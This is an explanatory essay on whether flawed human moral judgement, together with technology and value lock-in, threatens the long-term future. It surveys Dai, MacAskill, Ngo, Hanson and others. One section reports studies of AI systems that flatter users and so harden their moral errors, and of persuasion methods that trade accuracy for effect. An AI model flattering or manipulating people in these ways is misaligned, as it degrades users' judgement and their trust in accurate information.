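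In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith says that the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this is extremal Goodhart, in which a once-reliable measure fails under a very wide search. He does not find the argument conclusive, because its supporters still have to explain when and why the measure fails. He also cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific changes. Removing boredom entirely is a large change, and it does not show what would happen if people got bored a little less easily.

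Carlsmith's main point is that Yudkowsky's argument about the danger of AI systems with slightly wrong goals applies to people as well. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of perfect illusions or endless repetition. If they still held those views after reflection, they would be as dangerous by Yudkowsky's standard as a machine that wants only paperclips. Utilitarians who disagree slightly about the best kind of pleasure might be equally dangerous to one another. Someone who took this argument seriously enough would trust nobody else with the future. They could not even trust themselves for long, because reading a book or falling in love might change what they value.

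Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He expects a great many people to create futures far better than one full of paperclips. If differences in human values are less dangerous than the argument implies, he thinks we may also learn something about AI from that. The argument assumes that one set of values is pushed to an extreme and nobody can object. Small differences may do much less harm when people have to share power and resources.

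The AI safety researcher William Saunders raised a different doubt in a comment on Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). He suggested that a pretty good future might require only a few hard philosophical answers, even if the best possible future required many more. Dai agreed that humanity might get lucky. For example, he thought the greatest opportunities might involve influencing other universes much larger than ours. If this turned out to be impossible or not worthwhile, people would lose nothing by never learning how to do it. But he did not think anyone trying to reduce the risk should rely on such luck.

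Saunders then explained that by a pretty good future he meant something like human descendants living happy lives. He agreed that people could lose a great deal of value without more philosophical progress, but he didn't accept that their efforts were doomed without it. Dai replied that the problems he had described in 2018, such as persuasive but mistaken moral arguments, endangered even this modest goal.

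They disagree partly about what counts as a loss. But even a pretty good future requires answering some hard questions. The common-sense utopia contains very little suffering among animals and digital minds, so its inhabitants must have worked out which beings can suffer, or guessed correctly.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

A mistake is more likely to last if nobody knows about it. Evan Williams's *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015) argues that our own society is probably guilty of serious, large-scale wrongdoing without realising it. Its first argument is that most societies have done terrible things in good conscience, and we have no special reason to think ours is the exception. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice but saw nothing wrong with keeping slaves.

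Williams's second argument is that there are many separate ways to be badly wrong. People may be mistaken about which beings matter, what harms them, what they owe to future generations, or which problems are their responsibility. This argument depends less on history, so it is less open to the objection that people have learned a lot since their past errors, and that those errors do not show how many remain.

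Philosophical Disquisitions' *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019) gives an example with fifteen possible moral errors. If each has a 5% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Linch's *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)* (2019) notes that this assumes the errors are independent. If half of all societies had a 1% chance of making each error and the other half had a 9% chance, the figure would fall to about 45%, which is still uncomfortably high. But a single error would ruin everything only if the value of the future were more like a product than a sum, so that getting one factor badly wrong could remove most of the value of the rest.

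Williams argues that playing safe, for example by giving up meat in case animals matter more than most people think, cannot work in general, because guarding against one possible error can mean risking the opposite one. Permitting abortion is a terrible wrong if fetuses have full moral standing, but if they do not, forbidding it does women a serious wrong for no good reason. He recommends treating moral inquiry as urgent, and keeping enough spare resources and flexibility to change course quickly when people discover an error.

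Philosophical Disquisitions objects that these remedies are risky for the same reason. If people are uncertain about nearly everything, a free debate might lead them further from the truth, and a society that can reform itself quickly can also quickly adopt a disastrous ideology. In 2021, Linch worried similarly that people would do new and horrifying things in the name of good, with lasting results. Flexibility helps most if people can also reverse bad reforms. If a majority can change any law, including the one that guarantees the next election, it could cancel elections and the society would lose its flexibility.

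### How choices could become permanent

It is somewhat reassuring that societies have changed constantly and few decisions have lasted for ever. Many people therefore expect the effects of today's choices to "wash out" over time, with extinction as the main exception. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another of MacAskill's essays, argues that the causes of past change may end. Society could then settle into one lasting state, even if nobody can predict which.

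An outcome is *path-dependent* if different earlier events could easily have led to a different one. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence. Forethought favours a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society locks in at a certain time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. The feature does not have to stay the same. A society's values can be locked in even if its rulers remain free to change them, as long as they are very unlikely ever to do so.

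Until now, people who wanted to control the distant future have been limited by their own deaths and by their inability to determine what their successors would value. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, might remove both obstacles. A dominant government could give such a system a constitution to enforce, let it control the police and the army, and store copies of the system in many places. The system could reload its original version to check that later versions still had the same goals. Two rival countries might enforce a treaty in the same way. Rulers could also live indefinitely, through medicine or as digital minds. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the government and the army with copies of himself.

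The mechanisms most relevant to the human-safety argument don't require a tyrant. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones take over. If moral progress works the same way, it could stop once people can choose the values of their children or of the digital minds they create. Loving parents might ensure that their children share their moral convictions, when those children would otherwise have been the people most likely to question them. Adults may also become able to make permanent changes to their own minds. A believer could choose never to doubt again. Others might feel pressure to prove their decency by making themselves permanently horrified by whatever their community condemns at the time.

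Other sources of change could disappear. New inventions have often upset the existing order, but people may eventually discover nearly everything there is to discover. A single world power would have no rivals to push it to change. Several powers could also settle into a lasting balance if territory became much easier to defend than to attack, especially in space. The first groups to claim other star systems might then keep them for ever, so a careless decision about who may claim what could matter for as long as civilisation lasts.

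Whether a moral mistake becomes permanent depends partly on whether people correct it before they lock it in. Suppose that each year people have a 2% chance of correcting a mistake and a 1% chance of locking it in. About a third of such mistakes will become permanent. If the yearly chance of lock-in rises to 10% and the chance of correction stays at 2%, about five-sixths will.

Rulers could hold power forever without planning that far ahead. MacAskill describes a world government that can secure its position for only 10 years, but uses that time to secure the next 20 years, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government lasts depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time. If the risk is 10% in every period, the government has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or roughly 10,000 years, but it will almost certainly fall eventually.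 If the risk starts at 10% and halves with each period, the government has an 81% chance of never falling.

People who entrench their values may have good motives. MacAskill points out that it can look reckless for a tolerant society not to entrench its values, because fascists might one day take over. But people with mistaken values can use the same reasoning to entrench theirs.

MacAskill expects the variance in how good the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is his own judgement, and it depends on AGI arriving and technology then advancing extremely fast. Even if he is right, most of the variance would remain, so future generations would still have a lot to decide.

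### Whether survival leaves time to choose better

Some people think this uncertainty is a reason to worry about extinction first and leave the moral questions for later. According to this *option-value argument*, our descendants will know more than we do. If they survive and find that the future is going badly, they can change course or, in the worst case, choose to end civilisation. If humanity dies out, they can do neither. (Even extinction may not leave an empty universe. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived.)

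*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* explains why this reasoning is weak for moral views that prioritize preventing suffering. If future people are careful enough to discover that such a view is correct, and powerful and kind enough to act on it, their future was probably not going to be terrible anyway. The futures with the most suffering are more likely to have cruel or indifferent rulers, or nobody in control, so people there would be the least likely to use the option despite having the strongest reason to.

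Suppose that 20 out of 100 possible futures are bad, and that people would recognise a bad future and change course in 70 of the 100. If this ability were equally common in good and bad futures, people would correct 14 of the bad ones. But if only one bad future in ten had it, they would correct two, and the option to change course would be worth a seventh of what you would expect from the overall figure of 70%.

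The argument is stronger for honest mistakes. A society might treat digital minds badly because it misunderstands them, and still have free debate, good scientists and many people who would be horrified to learn the truth. Its descendants would have a real chance of correcting the mistake. They would have a much smaller chance if the mistake was to ban research on digital minds, or to let only the owners of digital minds vote on how to treat them. A mistake that destroys people's ability to correct mistakes can be far more dangerous than one that doesn't, even if it does less harm at first.

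A habit of reflection might also grow over time, if leaders are willing to pause in the first place. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* suggests that leaders who agree to pause for a month before a momentous decision might realize during that month that they need longer. This is lock-in escape velocity in reverse, because each short delay makes a longer one more likely.

### What MacAskill's estimates rest on

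MacAskill thinks humanity has a more than 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. If it does avoid one, he expects the future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible futures. He says the first view is widely held and cites surveys of AI researchers and forecasters. He bases the second on the argument that most moral views are fussy, meaning that they count only a narrow range of futures as close to the best, and he doubts that reflection and moral trade would lead people to that range.

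Suppose humanity's chance of survival is exactly 80% and a surviving future is worth exactly 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk to survival would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, which is a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise its value from 10% to 100% in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, which is a gain of 72%. The low value of surviving futures is therefore 36 times as large a problem as the risk to survival.

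This ratio depends heavily on the 10% figure. Someone with more easygoing values might expect surviving futures to be 80% as good as the best. Eliminating the risk to survival would then gain 16% of the best feasible value, and so would perfecting the surviving futures. MacAskill is also less sure that people can do much to improve the long-run future, and calls this the strongest argument against his position. He therefore claims only that the two tasks have roughly similar priority.

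His estimate covers more than moral mistakes. A surviving future could be worth only 10% because people knew what was right and preferred to please themselves, or because someone carried out a terrible threat. Honest errors of judgement account for part of the missing 90%, but the estimate does not show how much.

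## How much of the risk remains without artificial intelligence

If nobody ever built advanced AI but science and technology otherwise carried on, the first two premises of the human-safety argument would be no stronger or weaker, because they are about human judgement. The third would hold only if other technologies led people to make important decisions in unfamiliar situations. The last two would depend on whether people corrected their mistakes before some of them became permanent.

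Without AI, a few of the strangest cases would disappear or come much later. Nobody would have to decide whether artificial minds can suffer or should vote. Copies of people might still be possible if someone learned to scan a brain and simulate it on a computer, though many would call that a form of AI.

### Four technologies that would still raise new questions

| Technology | A moral question it raises | Whether people could reverse the choice |
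|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection and genetic engineering | Which traits may parents choose for their children? | They could stop choosing, but inherited changes would remain unless someone edited them out |
| Mood-altering drugs | Is contentment good if a drug causes it however badly someone's life is going? | Usually, unless the drug is addictive or removes the wish to stop |
| Surveillance | How much lawbreaking should a state be able to prevent? | Yes in principle, but those in power could use it to stop anyone who tried |
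| Space settlement | Who may claim new territory, and what do settlers owe children who never chose to live there? | Fairly easily near Earth, hardly at all between stars |

Companies already sell genetic scores for embryos. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points on average. Genetic engineering could do more. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Choices about temperament may be the hardest to reverse, because children selected for obedience would be less likely to object to them.

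Drugs can do great harm without AI. Opioids killed around 80,000 Americans a year between 2021 and 2023, but those deaths alerted people to the problem. If a safe pill made people content with a cruel marriage or a corrupt government, there would be no deaths to warn them. They might never see a reason to stop taking it, even though they could do so at any time.

Surveillance can stop a society from correcting its moral mistakes, as well as preventing crime. Sex between men was a crime in England until 1967. If the police had caught everyone who broke that law, fewer people would have been free to show by example that it was unjust. Without AI, however, watching a whole country takes a lot of people. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and even more informers for a population of 16 million. The regime still fell in 1989.

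People could abandon a base on Mars if they came to regret it. A settlement ten light-years away would be harder to abandon, because a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take a century to get there. But such journeys may be centuries off without advanced AI, which would leave time to discuss the rules first.

Premise 3 therefore still holds without AI, although new situations would probably arrive more slowly. Premise 5 holds in a weaker form. Some of these choices would be hard to undo, but a society that changed its mind could reverse most of them.

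### A mind that runs for a billion years

People's values might also change a great deal simply with the passage of time. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this central to his version of Dai's argument in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), which summarised six arguments without necessarily endorsing them. The argument is that no human is safe enough that giving them absolute power would lead to a good long-term future. On this view, building an AI that carried out the values of even a very altruistic person would not be enough.

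One form of the argument is that power corrupts and that people's morality is closely tied to how they want others to see them. Ngo thought there was a stronger and subtler form. In everyday life it makes sense to treat people as mostly rational agents who pursue their values, but this stops working in extreme cases, such as highly addictive experiences and unusual moral predicaments, which suggests that human values are somewhat incoherent. In another extreme case, if Ngo's own brain were run for a billion years, he thought his values would very likely change radically, in ways his original self would not endorse. Yet a good future requires one person, or a succession of people, to keep coherent and broadly acceptable values for astronomically long periods.

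Ngo wrote "broadly acceptable" because he did not know how much change people should be willing to accept. He was sure only that some values are unacceptable, such as wanting one's enemies to suffer as much as possible, and he was not confident that people would avoid drifting into them.

Ngo doubted that, over such periods, entrusting the future to any known institution would be much safer than entrusting it to one person. A small committee would probably be less erratic than an individual, but a larger one would run into the familiar problems of democracy, and he did not expect democracy to last for millennia. He mentioned Alex Zhu's suggestion that a person and a civilisation face roughly the same problem, because both consist of parts whose goals often differ. A committee also cannot average out errors that its members share, and people from the same culture share many.

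Without AI or brain scanning, nobody's brain will run for a billion years. The argument then applies to a long succession of generations, and much depends on whether they can recover from bad values. Suppose a civilisation with acceptable values has a 1% chance of losing them in any century. It will almost certainly lose them at some point within 100,000 years. But if a civilisation with bad values has a 10% chance per century of recovering, it will spend only about 9% of its time with bad values. Drift leads to a near-total loss only if recovery is impossible or extremely unlikely.

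Dai asked Ngo how this argument differed from the next one on Ngo's list, about misuse and accidents, such as people carelessly destroying themselves with a new technology. Researchers would call an AI unsafe if it caused a disaster while pursuing an otherwise good goal, and Dai thought humans who did the same should also be called unsafe. Another reader suggested that misuse involves people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, while the human safety problem is that perhaps everyone would be, given enough power and a strange enough situation.

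Ngo agreed. He imagined a world run by a few unusually wise and benevolent people, with an AI that obeyed their practical commands but could not help them with ethics. Misuse would no longer be a danger, but the human safety problem would remain. Dai accepted the distinction, though he would have called both human safety problems. He had focused on the long-term ones because the short-term ones were already widely recognised.

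Ngo later added a note saying his views had shifted significantly and he no longer really regarded this as an AI safety problem. That is a judgement about which field the problem belongs to, not how serious it is.

### Values that change and values that misfire

Ngo's argument combines two kinds of failure. In *value drift*, people's values change over time in ways that the earlier holders would not endorse, as would happen if people came to enjoy public executions again. In a failure to generalise, people keep the same values but apply them badly to a new situation. If industrial farming is wrong, shoppers who buy factory-farmed chicken out of old habit are an example.

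A constitution that fixed today's values forever would keep them from drifting, but it would also prevent people from correcting values that had begun to misfire. Drift is also not always bad. Many slaveholders, for example, would have been appalled by their descendants' opposition to slavery.

It can also be unclear which changes in values count as drift. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz reports a debate in which Robin Hanson's opponent said she would not mind if her taste in food changed, but would not want to lose the underlying value of having food she enjoys.

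In *Mistaking Context for Virtue* (October 2026), Hanson proposes a way to separate changed values from changed circumstances. He imagines giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and factual knowledge, without letting them meet anyone from today. They would change much of their behaviour even if their values stayed the same. Nobody can run this experiment, but Hanson guesses that they would still behave very differently from modern people. He takes this remaining difference as a measure of how far values have changed.

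Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thinks that technology and economic growth have changed the world much more than random value drift has. Nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery, disease and strict hierarchies should spread with it. On his account, people's values changed largely as a result of their new way of life and did not cause it. He estimates that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed from that of 10,000 BC less than half as much as it did.

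Another commenter pointed out that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the two have fairly similar climates and crops. With factory farming, such a difference could affect an enormous amount of suffering. Garfinkel agreed that cultural differences can be important and long-lasting, but thought technology had mattered more over longer periods. He added that random drift might become relatively more important if the pressure on societies to adapt weakened. Hanson believes this has already happened.

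### Hanson's account of cultural drift

In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson describes culture as a form of natural selection. People copy behaviour from many others, so useful habits can spread much faster than genes. But some features, such as laws and moral norms, have to be the same throughout a culture, because people punish anyone who departs from them. Those features can improve only if whole cultures differ and the worse ones shrink or disappear. Hanson compares this selection between cultures to driving, which goes well when the road is fairly straight, the car is slow and the driver can see. He thinks the conditions for such selection have become much worse since 1700.

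| | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cultures | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | A hundred or two national cultures, whose elites are much alike |
| Pressure from selection | Frequent wars, famines and pandemics | Cultures are so rich and peaceful that they almost never die |
| Time for the world economy to double | About 1,000 years | About 20 years |
| Attitude to change | People tried to live as their parents had | People admire those who change moral norms |

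He sees falling fertility as the clearest sign of trouble. In *Five Slogans Re Cultural Drift* (October 2026), he predicts that world population will start to shrink in about 30 years and that innovation will then almost stop. Insular religious groups such as the Amish, who double every 20 years, might eventually replace the world culture. Alternatively, civilisation might break up and rebuild itself, perhaps many times. Democracy, gender equality and open inquiry could disappear along the way. At their present rate of growth, the 400,000 or so Amish would need almost 300 years to reach eight billion, and much could change in that time.

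Hanson is still revising his explanation. In *Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift* (September 2026), he said that less variety, weaker selection and faster change did not seem enough to explain how quickly cultures had decayed. He added that artists, philosophers and political thinkers had begun to prize innovation because scientists and engineers were gaining status from it. People usually discover a new machine's faults quickly, but they may not know the effects of a new moral norm for decades or centuries.

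Nine days later, in *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, he noted that some values had changed without much activism. For example, people used to marry young and build a life together, and now tend to marry once they are established, though few campaigned for this. He now suspects that observers mistake a change in circumstances for a moral discovery. Wealthier parents with fewer children might spend more time with each child, and others might conclude that good parents have always owed their children that attention. More parents then do the same, which seems to confirm the discovery. One reader objected that they had never noticed anyone treating late marriage as a virtue.

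If Hanson is right, people would find it hard to detect drift by consulting their consciences, because a conscience that changes along with the culture will approve of where the culture has gone. In *Your Conscience Is Not A Moral Oracle* (September 2026), he says the biggest obstacle to fixing the problem is the habit of treating conscience as direct evidence about morality. His *Cultural Scope* (2026) gives some reason for hope. Modern societies let people vary their technology and business practices freely, he points out, so the shared culture controls fewer things and its drift is probably less severe.

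Only part of this account supports the human-safety argument, because Hanson judges cultures by whether they survive and spread. A cruel society with many children could do well by that standard, and he counts the rejection of slavery among the modern changes in norms. His point about feedback is more useful because it supports premise 4 without relying on AI. If the effects of a moral change take a century to appear, people may make several more changes before they can judge the first.

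### What artificial intelligence adds

Hanson thinks people who fear AI should fear the future in general. *AI is Acceleration* (2026) argues that most of what troubles people about AI would happen without it, only later. For example, descendants' values have always changed, whether or not their ancestors approved. In *AI Vs. Human Value Drift* (September 2026), he asks why people worry that AI systems' values will drift but trust their own descendants. Most people he has asked believe kindness is firmly built into human genes. He answers that culture determines most of what we admire in the people around us, and cites the Aztecs as an example of how alien human values can be.

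Garfinkel agrees with part of this, but he thinks human biology creates strong biases towards certain values, which AI systems need not share. It is therefore natural for someone worried about future beings with very different and bad values to worry about AI. A LessWrong commenter drew a different lesson from Hanson's comparison. The commenter argued that people tend to assume human drift is safe and conclude that AI drift is too, but that they could equally start from the danger of AI drift and become more worried about human drift.

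In the comments on Dai's 2019 post about philosophical difficulty, Rohin Shah argued that two of Dai's worries were independent of AI. Dai worried that people might want to be careful with AI but not know how, and that an AI's questions to its users might corrupt their values. Shah replied that people would need to learn how to be careful anyway, and that a corrupting question would presumably do the same damage if someone thought of it unaided. In his view, AI makes the problem more urgent, but the primary cause is that progress keeps producing new situations and humans generalise badly to them, especially on moral questions.

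Dai thought this made sense. He said that without AI, moral and philosophical progress would have a better chance of keeping up with technology, but he would still be quite concerned. In another discussion, he rejected the suggestion that AI makes no difference and said it could easily make the problem better or worse.

In his reply about corrupting questions, Shah overlooks how often people would meet them. A person might never think of the question that would corrupt them, while an AI could try thousands of variations on millions of users. How much risk remains without AI therefore depends on how common bad judgement is. If Dai's strong claim is true, and people usually judge badly in unfamiliar situations, most of the danger would remain. If only the weak claim is true, much of the danger would depend on something searching for the questions that corrupt people. Advertisers and politicians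 already search this way, but much more slowly than AI could.

The best current evidence about such a search concerns persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This does not show that the systems corrupted anyone's values. The donations may have done good, and persuading someone to give money once is very different from changing what they fundamentally care about.

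More worryingly, in a 2025 study of almost 77,000 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Dai had feared that AI would produce moral arguments that were persuasive but wrong. Such arguments would be harder to identify as false than the political claims in the study, many of which researchers can check.

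AI can also make people less likely to doubt themselves by agreeing with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated those answers as better and trusted them more. A company that gives users the answers they prefer could therefore make their moral judgement worse.

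AI can correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI reduced believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Conspiracy theories make factual claims that evidence can contradict, so this result may not apply to purely moral errors.

AI strengthens premise 3 by bringing about new situations sooner and creating new kinds of mind. It also strengthens premise 5, because a government that could automate the work of 90,000 secret police would no longer depend on their loyalty. Its effect on premise 4 is the most uncertain, because AI could help people correct their mistakes or stop them from noticing that they had made any. The invented figures below show why speed alone is not the main issue.

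| What AI does | Mistakes people correct each year | Mistakes that become permanent each year | Share that ends up permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds it | 2% | 0.5% | 20% |
| It makes both five times as fast | 10% | 2.5% | 20% |
| It speeds up correction twofold and permanence fivefold | 4% | 2.5% | 38% |
| It speeds up correction fivefold and permanence twofold | 10% | 1% | 9% |

If AI only sped everything up equally, as Hanson's view suggests, the same share of mistakes would become permanent, but sooner. Dai fears that AI will widen the gap between technology and philosophy, because moral philosophers can't test their ideas with experiments as engineers can. Shah was less sure of this, though he described his intuitions as fragile.

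Hanson suggests in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* (2026) that AI could end cultural drift. He reasons that people resist letting market competition govern more of human life but seem willing to let it govern AI systems, whose cultures would then have to adapt or fail. A reader asked why humans should want this, since the obvious way for such systems to adapt would be to stop relying on humans.

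## Proposed protections and where each could fail

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He had originally seen three ways a world with advanced AI could do this, and others had since suggested two more.

| Scenario | What it requires |
|---|---|
| People solve the important problems first and program the answers into AI | Philosophers quickly settle questions they have disputed for centuries |
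| People solve *metaphilosophy*, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it is done well, and program that into AI | An understanding of philosophical reasoning as good as our understanding of mathematical reasoning |
| AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or consults simulations of them | People whose reasoning is worth copying |
| Everyone stops technological progress before space settlement and reflects for thousands or millions of years | A worldwide agreement that holds the whole time |
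| AI systems serve their users, and protect those who care about philosophy until they find the answers | Enough such users, and no disaster in the meantime |

Dai had written about human safety problems partly in reply to the last suggestion, to show how hard it would be to keep those users safe. He thought these problems, together with competition and poor coordination, would make it hard to reach any of the five without something going wrong.

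The requirements are easier to meet if a partial solution is acceptable. The human-safety argument depends on all five of its premises, so a protection that made any one of them false would defeat the argument, and one that only weakened a premise would still reduce the risk.

### Slowing the changes down

One response to premise 3, that technology moves important decisions outside the familiar range, is to influence which technologies arrive first. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this *differential technological development*. He doubted that people could block a feasible technology for ever, but thought they could delay dangerous ones and speed up protective ones. Protecting moral judgement this way would mean speeding up technologies that help people understand new choices and delaying those that force such choices on them.

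They would have to know in advance which technologies strain moral judgement. Nobody listing technologies to delay in 1950 would have included the ventilator, because it saves lives, yet it left doctors unsure which patients were dead. Speeding up moral inquiry in general might require less foresight, but in the toy model of pace, people would have to keep speeding it up for as long as new problems kept coming faster.

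Competition is another obstacle, because a country or company that holds back may lose to one that doesn't. Some restraint has lasted anyway. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries banned cloning to produce children, and nobody has credibly shown that they have done it. However, few people stood to gain much from cloned children, and far more stand to gain from powerful AI.

Dai wants a pause in AI development now. In one discussion, another participant objected that a pause might do ten times as much good once AI was capable enough to help with the hard questions. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. He thought an early one would set a precedent and give researchers time to make later systems better at philosophy. His reply is convincing if each pause makes the next one easier, but if the public will tolerate only one long pause, an early one could prevent a later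 one.

### A long reflection

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted a more ambitious delay, the *long reflection*. People would first make civilisation safe from catastrophe, then work out what a good future is before taking steps they could not undo. This would weaken premise 4 by giving reflection more time, and premise 5 by postponing the permanent choices. In 2018 MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. During that time the expansion of the universe would carry distant galaxies out of reach, but Ord has estimated the loss at only about one part in five billion a year, or 0.0002% of what people could otherwise reach over the 10,000 years.

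Hanson called the long reflection a "crazy bad idea" in 2021. He argued that many small choices add up within decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. To prevent that for centuries, a world government would have to control people's lives much more closely than one that only prevented nuclear war. Such a government might also impose its own moral mistakes. Another risk is that someone captures the institutions that protect the reflection. A 90% chance of avoiding capture for 10,000 years would require the yearly risk to stay below about 1 in 95,000. For the same chance over a century, a yearly risk of about 1 in 950 would be low enough.

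Ord's version is less restrictive than Hanson's objection suggests. People would still pursue science, prosperity and justice, and would have to postpone only actions that might permanently close off the future. A ban on settling other star systems would be much easier to enforce than a ban on social change. But the settlement ban would not stop the gradual changes Hanson described, so people's values could drift while the debate continued.

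*thinking (ever better) will continue* asks whether history could naturally divide into a period of working things out and a later period of acting on the results. The two are hard to separate if people learn what they value partly by trying different ways of life.

A shorter reflection would need less enforcement. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) notes that MacAskill now thinks superintelligent AI could make the process quite short, and has the impression that others in the field seriously consider a reflection of weeks or months. Torges thinks this confuses two kinds of reflection. AI can greatly speed up *learning* (coming to more accurate beliefs) but not *becoming* (changing what one values), because becoming takes experience and practice on the timescale of a human life.

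Suppose an AI simulates a man's future many times and tells him he would give up his desire for revenge if he became a more whole person, but he still wants revenge. Torges argues that the prediction can only inform his choice, since he has not been through whatever would change him. Handing the decision to an AI does not avoid the problem, because he must first choose whether the AI should serve his present values or the values he would come to have.

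The prediction could still help him before he has changed. If he learns that nearly every simulation of him came to regret revenge, he has a reason not to do anything irreversible yet. Fast learning might therefore show people which decisions to postpone, even if they need decades to make those decisions well.

### Improving the judge

Other proposals would change the people who judge. *Unfit for the Future* (2012), by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, starts from claims much like the first three premises. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple technology. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and their sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. They also feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause, and hardly responsible for their tiny share of a harm that millions cause together.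 Modern weapons and climate change make these limits dangerous, and Persson and Savulescu doubt that voters in liberal democracies will willingly sacrifice enough for distant strangers.

They propose supplementing moral education with *moral enhancement*, the use of drugs or genetic changes to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. If it worked, it would weaken premise 2, that judgement is unreliable in unfamiliar situations.

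The evidence for any particular drug is weak. In 2010, Molly Crockett and colleagues found that a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, made healthy volunteers less likely to approve of killing one person to save several in emotionally vivid cases. A utilitarian could call that a decline in moral judgement, while someone who thinks such killing is wrong could call it an improvement. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2011 that oxytocin, a hormone often proposed as a way to make people kinder, made people favour their own group more. Researchers have since questioned many findings about oxytocin, so neither its benefits nor its dangers are well established.

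The philosopher John Harris objected that a person who cannot choose wrongly is not free to be good. Persson and Savulescu replied that a kind person who finds cruelty almost unthinkable is no less free than anyone else, which seems right for modest changes in motivation. They also acknowledged that the people who would have to use these techniques wisely are the same people who need them. A government with a mistaken idea of virtue could use the techniques to make its citizens more committed to that idea.

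More altruism would help most when people know what is right but lack the will to do it. It would help less in Dai's example of the creatures in a computer game, where even a very kind player might not know what is right.

Dai's preferred plan is to pause AI development and enhance human intelligence. More intelligent people might understand unfamiliar choices better and find errors in moral arguments sooner, which would weaken premises 2 and 4. In 2008, however, Persson and Savulescu warned that cognitive enhancement would also speed up science and give more people access to dangerous technology before their morals had improved. Dai's pause would partly address this worry by holding back the technology he considers most dangerous.

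The pause would have to last more than two decades for children from selected embryos to become researchers. Selection would currently add only about 2.5 IQ points, although if a whole generation gained that much, the share of people with IQs above 145 would rise by about 70%. But cleverer people may also be better at defending mistaken views, and in the trolley experiments advanced training did not protect philosophers from the effects of order and wording.

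### Protecting the judge

In 2018, Dai suggested keeping the people whose judgement is used out of strange situations, instead of making them better at judging those situations. An AI would aim at whatever idealised humans would value in reflective equilibrium. These humans might be simulations of human brains, living with other people in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. They would avoid sudden distributional shifts, and powerful people or AI systems outside could not manipulate them.

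Nobody has the computing power to run such a simulation, so Dai added a way to postpone it. The AI would at first learn from actual people, treating their judgements only as evidence of what the idealised people would want. If the actual people became corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI might later work out the idealised values directly. This protection would fail if the AI acted irreversibly on corrupted advice before it became capable enough to do so.

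Dai's proposal deals with premise 3 for the judges, but not for the questions they judge. For example, they would still have to decide what people owe to copied minds while living in a world without any. Shah objected that he would often trust real people in a situation more than idealised people reasoning about it from afar. Someone who has cared for a dying parent may understand end-of-life questions that a healthy person in comfortable surroundings does not.

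Christiano answered that the idealised people could choose any experience they thought would improve their views, and that they would be freer to do so than real people, whom technology and competition restrict. Shah agreed and said he had misunderstood the idealisation. He had thought it was meant to keep people away from experiences that could corrupt them, when it was meant to let them have those experiences once they were ready.

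They would still have to know when they were ready, and which experiences would teach them something without corrupting them. Shah noted that idealised people would choose not to undergo waterboarding, even if knowing what it was like would help them decide how to treat real people. Dai had pointed out that they might also selfishly favour themselves over the people whose future they were deciding. According to Vladimir Slepnev, another participant in these discussions, they might conclude that they were living in a simulation and therefore behave differently.

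Shah hoped that training the humans who supervise AI systems would remove many human safety problems. Christiano replied that this would work only for some of the people involved. Developers could train the supervisors who teach a system to be helpful, but the system would then serve ordinary users, and the developers could not replace those users with wiser people. He listed four kinds of measure to protect users:

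- research into how to deliberate well and what corrupts people's values
- AI systems designed to help people clarify what they really want
- institutions, policies and default settings that make corruption less likely
- more influence for highly wise people, for instance by helping them earn others' trust

Most of these protections work against premise 4 by helping people notice and correct their errors. Christiano expected that AI systems would eventually do far more of this work than humans, but thought people could suffer a lot of damage before then.

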